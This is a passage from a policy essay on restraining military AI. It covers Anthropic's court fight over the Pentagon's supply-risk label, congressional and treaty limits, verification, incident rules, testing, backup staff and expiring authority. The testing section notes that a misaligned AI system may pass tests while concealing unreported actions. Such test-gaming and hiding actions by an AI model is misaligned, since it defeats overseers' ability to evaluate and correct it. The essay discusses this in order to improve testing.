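Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked his first designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and end its contracts.

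On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, passed in 2018. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of defence contracts, despite the ruling in California.

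On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, also describes the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

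One argument for the supply-risk label, that Claude is unpredictable, could also support Anthropic's position. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If a model is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to trust its supplier, it is presumably too unpredictable to choose whom to kill, whichever company built it. But the judges were deciding who may weigh that risk, not how large it is.

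### What happens when one supplier says no

Other companies were ready to take Anthropic's place. On 23 February, four days before Hegseth's deadline, xAI accepted "all lawful uses" of its model Grok on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies kept supplying the Pentagon.

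In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir and other companies continued the work, and Maven became the targeting system that American forces used against Iran. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

A supplier's refusal restrains a military only if that supplier is hard to replace. Suppose four companies can build a system and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only one in sixteen. They could agree to refuse together, but whichever company broke the agreement would win all the contracts. Each company would therefore be reluctant to hold back unless it trusted the others, much like the rival states in the two-state model.

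Anthropic's refusal had some effect. The Pentagon spent months replacing a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite", and the public learned what the Pentagon was demanding from its suppliers. But the Pentagon also became harder to restrain through such refusals. The American Bazaar reports that, according to a Pentagon technologist, the dispute forced the department to diversify its AI providers. Another supplier, who had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, got it within weeks of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, though he could not prove the two were connected.

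Having several suppliers makes a faulty model easier to replace, but if a careful company refuses work, a less careful one may take it. Even so, a company that believes its model is unfit for a task has good reason to refuse to sell it for that task, because it expects the model to fail.

### Limits that Congress can set

A law applies to every supplier, so it avoids this problem. It also satisfies the Pentagon's own principle, since elected politicians write it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 includes the ban on AI decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 already made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The ban would be stronger, because the 2025 provision states a policy without forbidding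 anything.

The United States would give up very little under the ban, since no American leader is known to want an AI that launches nuclear weapons. The ban would matter mainly in the future, if faster missiles or a more hostile rival made such a system attractive. Limits that would constrain current plans have less support, and the committee left out the proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets. A committee's draft becomes law only if both houses of Congress agree on a text and the president signs it.

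Congress has done more to obtain information than to set limits. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, it required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 30 days. The following year it called for annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports don't prevent deployment, but they make it harder for an administration to loosen its rules without Congress noticing. They leave out most decision-support software because it is not a weapon.

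The usual objection, that a law restrains the United States and leaves China free, is weak against a ban on something the United States doesn't want to do, but stronger against a limit on drones that it might need over the Taiwan Strait. Congress can also repeal such limits. In 1993 it banned research and development that could lead to new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons. It repealed the ban in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, when the Bush administration wanted to study such weapons. This suggests that a legal limit can hold back a military in calm times, but the incentive to deploy early is weakest then anyway.

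### Promises between governments

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said this together. If each country believes the other, it has less reason to fear an automatic launch or to build its own system for launching automatically. The statement could therefore slightly reduce the chance of war and the fear of being left behind.

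But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had gone further, pledging human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Under the narrower wording, a president could make the final decision after an AI system had identified the attack, ranked the possible responses and recommended one. Neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance, and Biden left office two months after the statement. There is no public evidence that it changed any system in either country, though both may have been complying already.

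The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers far more uses. The United States launched it in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. They agreed to test military AI rigorously, train people to recognise its limits, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures can make a system less dangerous, and a state benefits from them even if its enemies ignore them. But the declaration is not legally binding, and Russia and China have not endorsed it. The Biden administration removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the original text before other states joined.

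An ally that follows the declaration might make its own systems safer, but it learns nothing about what an enemy is doing. Even American support for such promises has weakened. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 signed principles on military AI, and the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries went ahead.

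### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

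The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members act by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The talks also move more slowly than the technology. If AI companies release a new model every 90 days, they will release eight while the experts are drafting. Rules about what a weapon may do, and how long a person must have to stop it, would stay useful longer than rules about particular software.

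The convention has succeeded before. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held. Armies gave up little, because they had other ways of disabling an enemy soldier. Autonomous weapons are more useful, so anti-personnel mines may be a better comparison. Most of the world's states have joined the 1997 treaty banning those mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, joined when war seemed unlikely, but in 2025 they announced that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack.

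Still, the mine treaty led many states to destroy their stocks, and leaving it took months and attracted criticism. A treaty on autonomous weapons could delay early fielding in the same way, which would be valuable if testers used the time. But a state near a hostile neighbour will probably keep to a limit under pressure only if it can tell that the neighbour is keeping to it too.

### What an inspector could see

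The most important limits on military AI are among the hardest to check. A drone's owner could turn off the requirement for an operator's approval hours after an inspector examined its code. Copying software is also harder to detect than building missiles, which takes a factory that satellites can photograph.

The inspected state also has reason to refuse, because anyone who learns how its drones recognise a tank can work out how to disguise one. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack, and that for many weapons no inspection does both. Military software is an extreme case, because the details that would prove compliance are often the ones an enemy could exploit.

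Arms controllers have sometimes solved such problems by making a hidden difference visible. A bomber that carries cruise missiles can look much like one that doesn't, so the negotiators of the 1979 SALT II treaty required differences that an observer could see. The US Air Force fitted rounded fairings where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52G bombers met the fuselage, which let Soviet satellites count those bombers even though the treaty never formally entered into force. The table applies the same approach to some possible limits on AI.

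| Possible limit | What outsiders could see | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Almost nothing, unless captured drones have no antenna | Change a setting |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines | Separate bases, special storage and test flights | Convert a few vehicles in secret |
| No armed drones near a disputed border | Drones in the zone, on radar | Send them in during a crisis, in full view |
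| A cap on large drones | Airfields, factories and launchers | Build many small ones instead |

The limits that outsiders can check are mostly about places, numbers and hardware. These limits can still reduce the pressure to delegate, even if neither state knows anything about the other's software. If two states keep armed drones 100 km from a border, a drone flying at 200 km per hour needs half an hour to reach it, which gives people on the other side that long to find out what is happening.

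Data centres are visible too, because they need buildings, power and cooling. Their visibility could help verify a limit on training very large models, but not a limit on drone guidance, which runs on small, cheap modules.

Armed forces could also keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, as Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013. They would store a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters it. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint without seeing the weapon's software. But a record showing that an officer pressed a button doesn't prove that the officer had a real choice. An approval after 20 seconds would pass unless the agreement also set a minimum time for review.

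### Rules for encounters

Some measures reduce the chance of war without limiting what either side builds. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe several of these confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their main proposal for drones is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They also suggest marking such systems, keeping them out of some areas, and exchanging information about how each side tests its AI.

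Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Soviet and American ships had been harassing each other, sometimes causing collisions. The two navies agreed not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships in mock attacks, and not to shine searchlights at their bridges. They also met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued even when relations were bad. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in 1985. It needed no inspectors, because each navy could see how the other's ships behaved.

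A similar agreement could require drones to stay 500 metres from the other side's aircraft, or to withdraw after a warning shot. It could also limit automatic replies to, say, 90% of the force of the attack, so that an exchange would die out instead of growing. Neither side could confirm that rule by looking at a drone, but each encounter would give both some evidence of whether the other was following it. The annual meetings might be even more useful, because a government could explain that a machine had made a mistake before the next crisis gave its rival a reason to doubt the explanation.

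One weakness of relying on talks and rules for safe encounters is that states may stop talking when they most need to. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese officials have also long suspected that rules for safe encounters mainly make it safer for American forces to patrol near China. Unlike a ship's captain, who knows when a manoeuvre breaks the rules, an AI system may break them in a situation that its programmers never considered.

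In past incidents, leaders have seemed more willing to tolerate the loss of a machine than the death of a crew, which gives some reason for hope. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But people made the decisions to fire at the drone and not to retaliate, so the case provides little evidence about how two automated systems would behave.

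### More testing

A government can pay for better testing without its rival's cooperation. In the two-state model, a 5% chance of war starting each year means about a 14% chance of it starting during a three-year test programme. That is high enough that each state should field its system whatever the other does. If more testers and better ranges cut the programme to 18 months, the chance falls to about 7%, and two states that trust each other can both wait. More testing capacity can therefore reduce both the danger of a system and the pressure to field it before it is ready. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office do the opposite, unless the remaining staff skip tests.

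Independent testing has helped stop a weapon program during an intense rivalry. In the early 1980s the US Army was hurrying to buy the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, because it feared new Soviet helicopters. Congress created an independent testing office in 1983. Two years later, after disappointing tests, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun, although the Pentagon had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

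Unlike the Sergeant York, which performed badly, a misaligned AI system may perform well in tests. To expose the misalignment, testers would need to change the conditions unexpectedly, hide the signs of a test and look for actions that the system did not report. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes another risk, that states will field more systems if tests make the systems look safer. This is a reason to test the most powerful systems hardest, since a modest improvement in their safety could tempt a government to accept a danger that is still very large.

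### People who can still do the job

Trained people who can take over from an AI system make it easier to switch off. They also make falling behind less frightening, because an army that can fight without its software has less to lose if a rival's software is better. Suppose a headquarters keeps 100 people who can choose targets without AI, and they practise for two days out of every 20. The practice takes a tenth of their time, equivalent to ten full-time staff. If the headquarters had cut its targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20, that would be a small part of the staff time it saved, though the 100 would need other useful work when they weren't practising.

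Armed forces have restored old skills before. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. But teaching an officer to use a sextant takes much less effort than keeping a whole staff ready to run a campaign by hand. Commanders are also likely to reassign members of a backup team when they are short of people, as they will be in a war. A yearly exercise without the AI system, with published results, would at least show whether the backup team could do the job.

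### Authority that expires

A government could also make a system's authority expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The system's supporters would then have to show that it was still safe enough, whereas at present an official who wants to withdraw it has to prove that it is dangerous. Supporters could present its error rates, how many bad targets planted as tests the reviewers had caught, and the results of the last exercise held without the system.

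The main danger with expiry dates is that renewal becomes a habit. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and for more than four decades presidents have extended the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Expiry dates worked better for part of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. The government had used one provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and when that provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the practice. By then Edward Snowden had leaked details of the programme, so members knew what they were voting on. An expiry date probably does little to restrain a secret system unless the people who renew it can see how it has performed.

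A weapon must not shut off mid-battle because its authorization has expired, or an enemy would plan around the expiry date. It is safer for the system to drop to a lower level of authority, for example from selecting targets to proposing them, but this works only if people are ready to choose the targets themselves. In wartime, a senior official could grant short extensions. This would help with the commander who kept putting off suspending a suspect model for another ten days. If her authority to use it ran out after 20 days, she would have to ask someone outside the offensive for more time, and that person could consider the risk over the whole campaign instead of only the next ten days.
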